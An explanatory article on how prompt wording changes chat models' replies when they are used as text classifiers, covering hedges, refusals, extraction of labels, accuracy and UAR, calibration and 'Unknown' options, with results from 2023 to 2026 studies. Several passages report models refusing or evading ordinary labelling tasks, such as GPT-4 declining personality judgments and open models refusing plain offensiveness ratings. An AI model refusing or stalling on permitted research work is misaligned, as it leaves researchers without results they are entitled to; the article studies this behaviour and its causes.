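# How prompt wording changes ChatGPT's answers when it is used as a text classifier

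## Using a chat model to classify text

Text classification means sorting texts into a fixed set of categories. For example, a classifier might label a review as positive or negative, assign a news story to sport, business or politics, or judge whether a forum post suggests that its writer is at risk of suicide. For decades, getting a computer to do this required gathering labelled examples and training a program on them. With a chat model, users can skip these steps. They can give ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, an instruction in ordinary English followed by a text, and the reply usually contains a label. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the prompt contains no labelled examples and the model has not been trained for the task. The prompt is everything the model receives: the instructions, the question and the text that needs a label.

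A chat model writes free text, and what it writes depends on the wording of the request. Two researchers who ask about the same tweet in slightly different words may get different labels, or one may get a label and the other a paragraph about the difficulty of interpreting tweets. Amin, Cambria and Schuller encountered this problem in *Will Affective Computing Emerge from Foundation Models and General AI?* (2023), within months of ChatGPT's release, and later work has measured it on newer models.

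### From prompt to score

A human reader of the invented tweet "Third delay this week. Lovely work, Northline Rail" notices the sarcasm and labels the tweet negative. To get a label from a chat model, a researcher might write "Classify the sentiment of this tweet as positive or negative. Answer with one word," and add the tweet. Many services split the prompt into a system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, and a user prompt, which holds the text. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends this division for labelling work. *BTZSC* (2026), a standard test for zero-shot classifiers, uses a much stricter prompt, which describes the model as a text classifier, puts a letter in front of each permitted label, and requires exactly one letter with no words, punctuation or explanation.

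The model has no component that outputs a sentiment. It predicts text. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and the model computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. In the last step of that computation, which Fang and colleagues set out for social scientists, every token *k* has a score *sₖ*, and the scores determine the probability *pₖ* that token *k* comes next:

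$$s_k = \mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{h}, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} e^{s_v}}$$

Here **h** is a long list of numbers that the model computes from the prompt, and **w**ₖ is an equally long list of learned weights for token *k*. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the token's score. The sum in the denominator runs over all *V* tokens in the vocabulary. This is logistic regression with many thousands of possible outcomes instead of two.

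Suppose that for the rail tweet "Negative" gets a probability of 0.80, "Positive" 0.06 and "The" 0.05, and other tokens share the rest. The right label is then the most likely first token, but the model could start its reply another way, such as with "The", which might lead to "The tweet appears to be sarcastic". The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply ends. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of token is. At 0 the model always takes the most likely token, and higher values make less likely tokens more probable. Labelling studies usually set temperature to 0, though results can still differ slightly between runs.

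A program has to turn the model's reply into a label. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, assign a label only if exactly one of the permitted labels appears in the reply. This check accepts "Negative." but rejects "It sounds positive, but the sarcasm makes it negative" because it contains two labels, although a human reader would know the answer is negative. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used regular expressions (search patterns for text) and capped each reply at 20 tokens, so a model that begins with a preamble may be cut off before it gives the label. On a task that asks for a score from 0 to 2, Fang and colleagues warn of replies such as "two" and "this conversation scores a 2", which a program has to convert to a number even though their meaning is clear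 to a person.

A researcher can also compare the labels' probabilities for the first token of the reply and pick the label with the higher one, instead of letting the model write an answer. For the rail tweet, that means comparing 0.80 with 0.06. This method always produces a label, even when the probabilities are 0.0004 and 0.0003, and Pecher and colleagues caution that decisions based on such tiny values are effectively random. It also requires access to the probabilities. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested 19 language models through commercial services and got usable token probabilities from none of them. Most people who work with the leading models can use only the written reply.

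The final step is to compare the extracted label with the gold label, which comes from human coders or an objective record for the same text. If the program extracted "negative" and the gold label is also "negative", the model's answer counts as correct.

### A classifier that can only give a label

A trained classifier needs no extraction step. A common choice is RoBERTa, a language model far smaller than today's leading chat models, which researchers fine-tune (train further) on labelled texts from the task at hand. Its last layer has one output for each label. It calculates probabilities much as in the formula above, but the denominator sums over two labels instead of a vocabulary. The two probabilities therefore add up to 1, and the classifier returns the label with the higher one. If it misses the sarcasm in the rail tweet, it might assign 0.55 to positive and 0.45 to negative. That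 answer is wrong, but it is easy to count as an error. The classifier would return positive or negative even for a cake recipe or a blank line.

Decision models, a new kind of commercial model, have the same property without training for each task. They take a question and a list of permitted answers, and return one of those answers along with a probability for each answer on the list. The first on the market was TypeSafe's Jev, released in September 2026. Ibrahim and Zaki ran Jev and two small open models of this type on their test collection and got no invalid answers in 23,703 calls. They also ran 19 chat-style models on 7,977 texts each, and every one gave some replies without a valid label. GPT-5.6 Sol had the fewest, at 9, and Mistral Medium the most, at 392, or nearly 5% of its texts. Claude Fable 5.1 gave 312 invalid replies despite being one of the more accurate models in the comparison,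 so skill at the task does not seem to prevent the problem.

### Why the model answers like a conversational partner

After its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, a model continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with the raw version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A model with further training answers in one sentence and stops.

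Preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a large part of that further training. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. First, people judge the model's replies, for instance by choosing the better of two. A second model, the reward model, then learns from these judgments to predict how people would rate new replies. Finally, the developers adjust the chat model so that its replies get higher predicted ratings.

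A chat model responds as one side of a conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, calls that side "the assistant". An assistant may reasonably give more than a one-word answer. The *Model Spec* lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from mistakes, and it calls for a refusal or a "safe completion" for certain categories of request. Such responses suit a worried person who asks about a friend's message, but they get in the way when a program reads the output. OpenAI acknowledges that such programs typically need a precise format.

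Preference training can also make a model hedge less. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human raters mark down replies that refuse or admit doubt, so models learn to assert things with confidence. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but its argument is plausible enough that researchers can't assume more preference training means more hedging. They have to test whether a particular model hedges too much or commits too readily on a particular task.

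### The kinds of reply

A researcher who asks a chat model for labels gets one of six kinds of reply. The examples below are invented. The refusal and the block are replies to a question about whether a post shows a suicidal tendency, and the others are to the question about the rail tweet.

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare label | "Negative" |
| Label with a hedge or warning | "Probably negative, though one line is not much to go on." |
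| Hedge without a label | "There is too little information here to determine the sentiment." |
| Refusal | "I'm not able to assess whether this person is suicidal." |
| Label in an unreadable format | "Sentiment score: −1" |
| Block by a filter | An error notice, "Request blocked", with no text from the model |

A hedge expresses doubt or points to a lack of information. A warning is a caution or help message that the model adds because the text is sensitive, such as a crisis line number after the word "yes". In a refusal, the model declines to do the task. The filter in the last row is a separate system that checks inputs or outputs and can block them, so a blocked request may reveal nothing about what the model would have written.

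An extraction program checks only whether a reply contains a label, so the last four kinds can all end up as the same empty cell in a spreadsheet, although a better prompt might fix one of them and have no effect on another. Worse, the program may record a hedge as an answer. "I cannot tell whether this is negative" contains exactly one permitted label, so simple string matching would record it as "negative", and the researcher would perhaps count it as correct.

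### Accuracy and unweighted average recall

Most studies report accuracy, the share of all texts that get the right label. Many add unweighted average recall, or UAR. The recall of a class is the share of its texts that the model labels correctly. With *C* classes, *Nᵢ* texts in class *i*, *N* texts altogether and *Rᵢ* for the recall of class *i*,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{C} N_i R_i \qquad\qquad \text{UAR} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} R_i$$

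Accuracy weights each class by its size, while UAR gives every class the same weight. The two are equal when all classes are the same size, as *Reweighting Framewise Attention in Video Transformers for Facial Expression Understanding* (2026) notes for facial emotion recognition. Some fields call UAR "balanced accuracy", the name used in *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020).

The difference between accuracy and UAR matters when one class is rare. If 50 of 1,000 forum posts come from people at risk of suicide, a program that labels every post "no" is right 950 times, for an accuracy of 95%. Its recall is 100% on the "no" class and 0% on the "yes" class, so its UAR is 50%, the same as coin tossing would achieve on average. A model that correctly labels 40 of the 50 at-risk posts and 855 of the other 950 has a lower accuracy, 89.5%, but a higher UAR, 85%. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*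 (2026) uses UAR to score emotion recognition in speech so that frequent emotions do not dominate the result.

### Why researchers use chat models for labelling

Chat models are appealing as text classifiers largely because they are convenient. Training a classifier for a new question, such as whether a speech contains a threat, requires a set of hand-labelled texts, whereas a chat model can start with a paragraph of instructions, which a researcher can rewrite to change the categories. A smaller set of hand-labelled texts is still necessary to check the results. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that tested language models as labellers for social science or gave guidance on the practice, and 85 of them recommended it, at least under certain conditions.

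Ibrahim and Zaki's September 2026 comparison covered 18 tasks, including emotion, stance, politeness and misinformation. The chat-style models cost between about 4 cents and $7.90 per 1,000 texts. The study scored them by macro-F1, which treats classes equally, as UAR does, but also penalizes false alarms. The best zero-shot model of 2026 beat GPT-4's 2023 results on 16 of the 18 tasks. A fine-tuned RoBERTa still beat the best zero-shot model on 9 of the 17 tasks where they could be compared. On judging empathy in peer-support conversations, RoBERTa scored 71.6 and the best zero-shot model 31.4, but on detecting whether a word had changed its meaning, the zero-shot model led by 84.9 to 62.3.

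Human coders are an imperfect standard too, and Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that recent models agree with human coders about as well as the coders agree with one another. But researchers usually use labels for further analysis, and labeling errors carry over into the results. Baumann and colleagues used 18 models to produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published social science, then ran typical statistical tests on those labels. Even with the strongest models in that study, which predate those of 2026, the tests led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses.

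## Asking for the answer and asking for a guess

In early 2023, researchers had to type each ChatGPT request into its website because OpenAI did not yet offer a way for programs to query it. Amin and colleagues entered 1,364 texts this way, using the version released on 30 January 2023. They noticed that ChatGPT often hedged when they asked for the answer but gave a label when they asked for its guess, though they did not measure the difference. Their results show where hedging was justified, and later studies help narrow down why the wording mattered.

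### Three tasks and 1,364 texts

For the personality task, ChatGPT judged whether a speaker was low or high on each of the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. It worked from transcripts of 509 video clips, each 15 seconds long and with one speaker. To produce the labels, people had compared pairs of clips and picked the speaker who showed more of a trait. A statistical model had turned their choices into scores between 0 and 1, and Amin and colleagues used 0.5 as the line between low and high. The labels therefore record the impressions of viewers who saw and heard the speakers, whereas ChatGPT got only the words, perhaps 40 per clip at an ordinary speaking speed.

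The sentiment task used 359 tweets with a positive or negative label. The suicide task used 496 Reddit posts, labeled only by the forum, or subreddit, where they appeared. Posts from "SuicideWatch" and "depression" counted as suicidal, and posts from "teenagers" did not. No clinician assessed the writers. A post in "depression" that never mentions suicide therefore has the gold label "yes", and a suicidal post in "teenagers" has the gold label "no".

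The sentiment prompt began "What is your guess for the sentiment of the text", followed by the tweet in quotation marks. It offered positive, neutral and negative as answers, although no tweet in the test had a neutral gold label. It ended "it does not have to be correct. Do not show any warning after." For the suicide task, ChatGPT had to guess whether a person who said the text "has a suicide tendency or not" and answer yes or no. For personality, it had to guess the five traits "of someone who said" the words in the transcript and list low or high for all of them at once.

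ChatGPT accepted only about 25 to 35 requests an hour, so the whole test needed roughly 40 to 55 hours. The researchers entered 25 texts one after another in the same conversation, then opened a new one. This may have affected the replies, because a chat model receives the earlier conversation along with each new message. By the twenty-fifth text, the prompt also held 24 questions and ChatGPT's replies to them. If the first few replies were bare labels, the later ones probably were too, and an early hedge could have made later hedges more likely.

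Amin and colleagues compared ChatGPT with three classifiers they trained on about 6,000 transcripts, 1.4 million tweets and 138,000 Reddit posts, all labelled. The strongest was a small neural network that took its input from RoBERTa. Another used Word2Vec to turn each word into a list of numbers, learned from news articles, and averaged these lists over the text. The simplest, a bag-of-words classifier, used weighted word counts and ignored word order.

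The table gives the results as percentages. The "commoner label" column, calculated from the class counts, is the accuracy of a rule that gives every text the more frequent label. That rule always has a UAR of 50%.

| Task | Commoner label | ChatGPT | RoBERTa | Word2Vec | Bag of words | ChatGPT, UAR | RoBERTa, UAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 65.4 | 46.6 | 66.0 | 65.2 | 59.7 | 50.1 | 50.9 |
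| Conscientiousness | 56.2 | 57.4 | 63.7 | 62.7 | 55.6 | 57.7 | 60.8 |
| Extraversion | 58.0 | 55.2 | 66.0 | 59.9 | 55.2 | 54.0 | 62.3 |
| Agreeableness | 66.8 | 44.8 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 58.5 | 48.4 | 51.9 |
| Neuroticism | 53.8 | 47.2 | 62.1 | 56.8 | 56.0 | 49.1 | 61.2 |
| Sentiment | 50.7 | 85.5 | 85.0 | 79.4 | 82.5 | 85.5 | 85.0 |
| Suicide | 66.7 | 92.7 | 97.4 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 91.2 | 97.4 |

On the sentiment task, ChatGPT matched RoBERTa without any training for the task. Its lead was half a point, or two tweets. On the suicide task, it trailed RoBERTa by almost five points and did only as well as the bag-of-words classifier, which suggests that the forums differ enough in vocabulary for a program to tell most posts apart by counting words. On the personality task, ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 57.4%, significantly below RoBERTa's on every trait.

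### What the researchers noticed about wording

Amin and colleagues tried other wordings before settling on these prompts. When they asked the question directly, without mentioning a guess, ChatGPT often replied that it had little information and could not answer exactly. When they began with "Can you guess", the reply could start "No, I cannot accurately answer whether". They got labels when they asked "What is your guess" and said the answer did not have to be correct. They concluded that a question should be "assertive and specific".

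They ran no controlled comparison of the wordings and gave no counts, so "many instances" could mean a tenth of the texts or most of them. They also didn't report which of the three tasks produced the hedges. Their final prompts contain the word "guess", excuse errors, list the permitted answers and forbid warnings. Any one of these differences from a bare question might have been enough on its own.

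A proper test would put the same texts to the model under each wording, with a new conversation for every text, and count labels, hedges and refusals. It would separately vary the opening ("what is" or "can you"), the word "guess", and the permission to be wrong. This would have taken weeks under a limit of 30 requests an hour. A program can now do it in an afternoon, but no one appears to have published such a comparison for a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether "What is your guess" still gets labels when a direct question does not. In Ibrahim and Zaki's 2026 comparison, under 5% of every model's replies were invalid, which suggests that the phrase would now prevent few invalid replies on ordinary labelling tasks.

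### Why a guess might be easier to get

"Can you guess?" is literally a question about ability, to which "no" is a possible answer, but people ordinarily use it as a request. Such requests were common among ChatGPT's users at the time. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) analysed 1,000 prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and found 83 in the form "Can you translate this song?". An equally large sample from 2025 contained 51, as users turned to fragments and pasted text with no instruction.

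A literal reading of "can you" may have added to the problem, but it cannot be the whole cause. If it were, ChatGPT should have answered "no" (or a useless "yes") even for tweets with an obvious sentiment, and direct questions should have worked, but ChatGPT hedged on those too. The reply that Amin and colleagues quote is also about answering *accurately*, though nobody had asked for accuracy.

Some models have trouble with indirect requests. In a Korean test reported in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025), most models did worse on indirect speech acts than on direct ones, with Claude 3 Opus the exception. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) describes smaller and open models as prone to literal readings, and the best models as close to human performance on some tests.

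For sentiment prompts, though, the form of the question seems to do little harm. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, varied one word at a time in prompts such as "Can you find this movie review positive?" and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". A model that took this as a question about its abilities would give the same answer for every review, and its accuracy would fall to about 50%. With "can", Meta's LLaMA 30B averaged 85.2% on sentences from film reviews, near the top of its range. OPT-IML 30B, which was trained to follow instructions, averaged 92.8%, close to its scores with "could" or "would". Because only "yes" and "no" counted, the experiment could not show whether "can you" makes a model hedge.

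A more promising explanation is that a guess has to meet a lower standard than an assertion. Someone who declares a stranger neurotic after hearing 40 words can expect to be asked how they know, unless they were only asked to guess. ChatGPT learned from human writing and then from human ratings of its replies, and it could have picked up the distinction from either. If this explanation is right, ChatGPT should hedge more often on texts that contain little evidence, and so more often on transcripts than on tweets. Telling it that it may be wrong should reduce hedging even without the word "guess". The extra labels obtained by asking for a guess should also be less accurate than the labels a direct question already gets, because they belong to harder texts. Amin and colleagues did not record which texts drew a hedge, so their data cannot confirm any of these predictions.

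Later experiments do show that models change how much evidence they require when the prompt tells them to. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) asked three small models questions about images that lacked the evidence to answer them. Some prompts included an instruction to refuse if the image lacked enough evidence or the answer was uncertain. InternVL3-8B refused 26.6% of the questions without this instruction, and placing it before the question raised that rate by 38.9 percentage points. Across the three models and two placements, the increase ranged from 19.4 to 45.2 points. An instruction to refuse only harmful requests had a much smaller effect, between −2.3 and +13.2 points, so the increase does not come simply from mentioning refusal. The experiment did not include prompts that asked for a guess, but it tested the opposite change by keeping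 the question the same and raising the standard of evidence.

Prompt wording can also lower a model's standard for answering. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) gave models the factual questions they had declined to answer a second time, with an instruction to always answer, and most models then rarely refused. The word "guess" may be only one of several ways to tell a model that an uncertain answer is acceptable.

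Simply asking for the label can be enough to get an answer. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 16 open models with three versions of the same question: one plain, one that ended "Only answer with the label", and one that also required the model to pick an option. Their main prompts asked how a person from a particular group, such as a Muslim or a disabled person, would label the text, and some refusals were surely about the group. When the task was to rate offensive language, Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7% of the plain questions but only 13.2% of all requests. Each version made up about a third of the requests, so nearly all of its refusals must have come from the plain one. The figures for Qwen1.5 32B, 52.0% and 17.3%, imply the same. Llama 2 13B, however, refused 74.3% of the plain questions and 87.4% of all requests, so the stricter versions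 must have increased its refusal rate. Over the whole experiment, the choice of model and task mattered more than the wording.

OpenAI's training may also have made ChatGPT avoid unfounded claims about people. In that case, hedges should appear in answers about personality and suicide, where the prompts referred to "someone" and "a person", and hardly ever in answers about the sentiment of a tweet. Wording the prompt to be about the text instead of its writer should reduce the hedging. The word "guess" should help less, because a guess about a stranger's mental health is still a claim about the stranger.

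There is some evidence of such wariness in GPT-4. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) asked five models whether a text expressed each of the Big Five traits. They told the models "You are evaluating the content of the text, not the person" and required a single digit, 1 or 0. GPT-4 still often refused or evaded the question, which they attribute to its safety constraints, whereas smaller models more often misunderstood the task or objected that they lacked context. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024) instead presents the task as a game. Its prompt for inferring facts about Reddit users starts "Let us play a guessing game" and requests three guesses for each fact. The prompt alone doesn't show whether the model would have refused or evaded a plainer request.

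The lower standard of evidence for guesses best explains the 2023 observations, since it accounts for the results of the direct question and "Can you guess" as well as the wording that worked. Training that made ChatGPT wary of making claims about people could also have contributed on two of the three tasks. Counting the hedges per task would have helped considerably to distinguish these explanations. Many hedges about tweets would suggest that the standard of evidence was responsible, while no hedges about them would suggest that the training was.

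### Whether ChatGPT was right to hedge

ChatGPT's hedge that "there is little information" can be true, even though a researcher who wants labels will see it as a failure. The class counts can be used to check whether it is true.

A program that answered "high" for openness every time would have been right on 333 of the 509 transcripts (65.4%), while ChatGPT was right on 46.6%. Giving one fixed answer for each trait would also have been more accurate than ChatGPT on extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. ChatGPT did better only on conscientiousness, by about six transcripts.

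Accuracy below 50% might suggest that ChatGPT had the trait backwards, but it did not. For openness, the two published scores are enough to work out the recall on each class:

$$\frac{333\,R_{\text{high}} + 176\,R_{\text{low}}}{509} = 0.466, \qquad \frac{R_{\text{high}} + R_{\text{low}}}{2} = 0.501$$

Solving for recall gives about 39% for "high" and 61% for "low". ChatGPT answered "high" for about 39% of speakers whether viewers had rated them high or low, so its answers had practically no connection with the gold labels. Accuracy was below 50% because most speakers were rated "high" and ChatGPT answered "low" more often. The prompt didn't indicate the cutoff between the two.

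The trained classifiers help show whether ChatGPT did poorly because the transcripts held too little information or because it lacked skill. After 6,000 training transcripts, RoBERTa barely beat the fixed answer on openness and agreeableness, and its UAR of 51 to 52% was close to chance. For those traits, the words of a 15-second clip seem to contain very little that any method could use. But RoBERTa reached a UAR above 61% on both extraversion and neuroticism, so the transcripts did contain some evidence about those traits that ChatGPT failed to use. Hedging was appropriate on all four traits where ChatGPT lost to the fixed answer, but "little information" was the right reason for only two of them.

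Newer models have not made the task much easier. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) had GPT-4.1 Mini and two open models estimate personality from interviews with 518 adults who had also filled in a questionnaire. The highest correlation between estimate and questionnaire was 0.27, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When they cut the interviews to 100 tokens, still longer than most of the 2023 transcripts would be, the correlations for most traits fell below 0.06. GPT-4o Mini gave nearly the same estimates each time it ran, so a researcher who checked only for stable answers would have found nothing wrong.

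On the suicide task, ChatGPT reached 92.7% accuracy and a UAR of 91.2%, while always answering "no" would give 66.7% and 50%. The scores imply that it answered "yes" for about 143 of the 165 posts from the two mental-health forums and "no" for about 317 of the 331 others. A researcher who believed the reply "I cannot accurately answer" would have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT could not do the task.

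ChatGPT could, however, tell one kind of forum from another. The question in the prompt was whether a person had a suicidal tendency, and the gold labels cannot settle that for any individual writer. Caution was a reasonable response to that question, even though a "yes" or "no" usually matched the gold label. The sentiment labels do answer the question in the prompt, and ChatGPT scored 85.5% against 50.7% for the fixed answer, so it had little reason to be cautious.

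Asking for a guess therefore produced useful labels for tweets and Reddit posts. For personality, it produced low and high labels that looked just as usable but were mostly worse than giving the same label every time.

### From "What is your guess" to "My guess is" forbidden

In July 2023, the same researchers queried a version of GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's new API with revised prompts (Amin, Cambria and Schuller, 2023, *Can ChatGPT's Responses Boost Traditional Natural Language Processing?*). They kept "What is your guess" and the permission to be wrong, explaining that "What is the answer" or "Can you guess the answer" could lead ChatGPT to reply that it was not sure. They now also asked for a short explanation and ruled out "neutral" as an answer.

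About 5% of the replies contained both label words or neither, and the researchers excluded these when they scored ChatGPT's labels. They had no direct question for comparison, so we can't tell from this figure how much asking for a guess helped.

ChatGPT was also weak on personality in the larger test set of 1,997 transcripts. On every trait except conscientiousness, it was again less accurate than always giving the more common label would have been. Its accuracy for openness was 65.5%, compared with 66.9% for always answering "high", and its accuracy for agreeableness was 53.4%, compared with 66.7% for the more common label. On suicide, its accuracy was 94.5%.

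A month later, Amin, Mao and colleagues (2023) did not ask for a guess in *A Wide Evaluation of ChatGPT on Affective Computing Tasks*. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that they were experts at the task and should reply only with the permitted labels. They also banned phrases such as "My guess is". The vast majority of replies to these short-answer tasks were easy to convert into labels.

The GPT-3.5 version in August was the same as in July. If that version gave definite answers only when invited to guess, hedged answers should have returned in August, but apparently few did. Telling the model to choose seems to have worked at least as well as inviting it to guess.

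However, the March and August prompts also differed in other ways, which makes their results hard to compare. The August prompts added an expert role and much stricter format rules, and the researchers placed these instructions in the system prompt. The August prompts also asked about texts instead of people. In March the suicide prompt had asked about "a person", and in August it asked whether "the text expresses a tendency for suicide". For personality, the models now had to decide which of two texts expressed more of a trait. If ChatGPT tended to hedge when asked to judge people, this change alone could have removed some of the hedges.

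The firmer wording did not improve the answers where there was little evidence. In the new personality task, where random guessing would score about 50%, GPT-3.5 scored between 48.9% and 55.5% depending on the trait, GPT-4 between 49.7% and 57.4%, and RoBERTa between 58.1% and 61.6%. GPT-4 scored 93.5% on the suicide task and 84.1% on sentiment. With this prompt, nearly every reply gave a readable label, but thousands of those labels were close to random.

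### Demanding a straight answer

Asking "What is your guess" lowers the stakes. *Demands Are All You Need* (February 2026), an experiment that a high-school student posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that raising the pressure also removes hedges. It compares three ways of asking 100 questions. Half had factual answers, such as the boiling point of water, and half were matters of opinion, such as whether remote work is better than office work. The gentle version invited "any caveats or nuances you think are important". The neutral version was the bare question. The demanding version added "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me."

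GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered every version of every question once, for 900 replies in total. GPT-4o-mini then scored each reply for hedging from 0 (none) to 4 (avoids commitment). A human rater scored 100 of the replies, matching GPT-4o-mini's score exactly on 67 and coming within one point on 92.

| Mean hedging score | Gentle | Neutral | Demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
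| Factual questions | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Opinion questions | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |

The headline result, a fall from 2.38 to 0.43 on opinion questions, exaggerates the demand's effect because the gentle version had asked for caveats and got them. Compared with the bare question, the demand lowered the score by 1.16 points, which is still a large effect on a five-step scale. The score also partly measures whether the models followed the instruction to use "no qualifiers". Under the demand, the three models had similar averages, between 0.13 and 0.26.

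The scores measure style, not correctness, and most of the opinion questions have no gold label. When asked for a straight answer on whether eating meat is ethical, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 said it was not, then added that it had left out the qualifiers on request and that doing so "was misleading". No other reply among the 900 contained this kind of self-criticism, though Gemini sometimes explained why it would not comply. The experiment covered only small, inexpensive models, and larger ones may respond differently.

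The result for the gentle version may be the most useful one for classification. A sentence inviting nuance raised hedging on factual questions from almost nothing to 0.81. Researchers who add a similar polite sentence to a labelling prompt could cause hedging that they later have to remove.

### Asking for a guess and a confidence

When a prompt invites a guess or demands an answer, labels that the model could support well look the same as labels it could hardly support. One remedy is to ask for a best guess and the probability that it is right. Another is to offer an explicit "unknown" option, which the next section covers.

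The number is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers with a stated confidence of 80% turn out right about 80% of the time. A common measure is the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here *pᵢ* is the stated probability that answer *i* is right, and *yᵢ* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. Of ChatGPT's 2023 guesses about openness, 46.6% were right. If it had stated a confidence of 0.9 for every guess, its Brier score would have been 0.44. If it had stated 0.5 every time, the score would have been 0.25. Stating 0.5 is a hedge that a program can read, and it would have let the researchers see that these labels were unreliable.

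Models often state confidence that doesn't match their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate one was not the best calibrated. Several scored below the benchmark's baseline for calibrated random answers, despite reasonable accuracy. Stated confidence from small models can be nearly useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

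Stated confidence may still be better than the probabilities computed inside the model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that stated confidence was the better calibrated of the two for models trained to follow instructions. Researchers whose provider does not release token probabilities also have only stated confidence to work with.

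The confidence a model reports can change with the wording of the request. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models gave more stable numbers than smaller ones when the request changed. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a confidence between 0 and 1 on 100 questions, using two phrasings. The two sets of numbers correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. That is close enough to rank answers by confidence, but an answer could still pass a fixed cut-off such as 0.7 under one phrasing and fail it under the other.

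In 2023, a trustworthy confidence figure would have helped most on personality. In the one reported attempt to get one for that task, a 2025 study summarised by Di Cursi and colleagues, Piastra and Catellani asked GPT-4 for its confidence along with its personality scores. The confidence figures were unreliable, and asking for them made the personality predictions worse.

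## Allowing "unknown" or "neutral" as an answer

If the prompt allows "unknown" or "neutral" as an answer, a model can give uncertain cases a label that a program can read, instead of a hedged reply. But the model may also choose that label for texts it could have classified correctly, so changing the list of permitted answers can change the results even when the question stays the same.

In the March 2023 sentiment test, "neutral" could never match a gold label, because Amin and colleagues had dropped all 138 neutral tweets. ChatGPT may have answered "neutral", perhaps with good reason, for some of the 52 tweets it got wrong. Accuracy fell to 77.7% with the July prompt, which forbade "neutral". But Amin and colleagues used different tweets each time, so the drop doesn't measure the ban's effect.

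The label "neutral" can mean several things. "The parcel came on Tuesday" expresses no sentiment, "Great screen, awful battery" expresses two, and "Well, that was something" could be positive or negative. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026), a comparison of models that judge whether a text is for or against something, defines neutral to cover texts with no discernible stance, unrelated texts, plain reports and texts too ambiguous to label. Readers therefore can't tell from a reply of "neutral" whether the model found no stance or could not decide. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 confused "favor" with "against" far less often than the decision model Jev did, but the gap was much smaller for errors involving "neutral".

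### Adding "Unknown" to true-or-false questions

The most detailed experiment on an added option uses logic puzzles. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025, revised 2026), Ling, Liu and colleagues used 500 puzzles from FLD, a collection of artificial puzzles that need 1 to 20 steps of deduction, and 500 from FOLIO, a collection of puzzles that people wrote in ordinary English. Each puzzle gives some facts and a conclusion, which was true in half of the puzzles and false in the other half.

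In the first run, the prompt asked whether the conclusion was true or false, and the model reasoned step by step before answering. In the second run, the prompt asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined" and added "Unknown" to the list of answers (for FOLIO, the words were "uncertain" and "Uncertain"). Every puzzle had a definite answer, so "Unknown" was always wrong.

The table gives the results as percentages. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the accuracy on the puzzles where the model still chose true or false.

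| Model and collection | Accuracy, two answers | Accuracy with "Unknown" added | Share answering "Unknown" | Accuracy of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9 | 23.2 | 69.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5 | 54.1 | 38.6 | 88.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0 | 75.4 | 19.4 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2 | 72.0 | 22.2 | 92.5 |
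| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0 | 79.2 | 15.4 | 93.6 |

On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points, and 34.5% of the answers became "Unknown". Accuracy among the remaining answers was higher in every row, rising from about 79% to 91% on average. The option therefore removed a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones.

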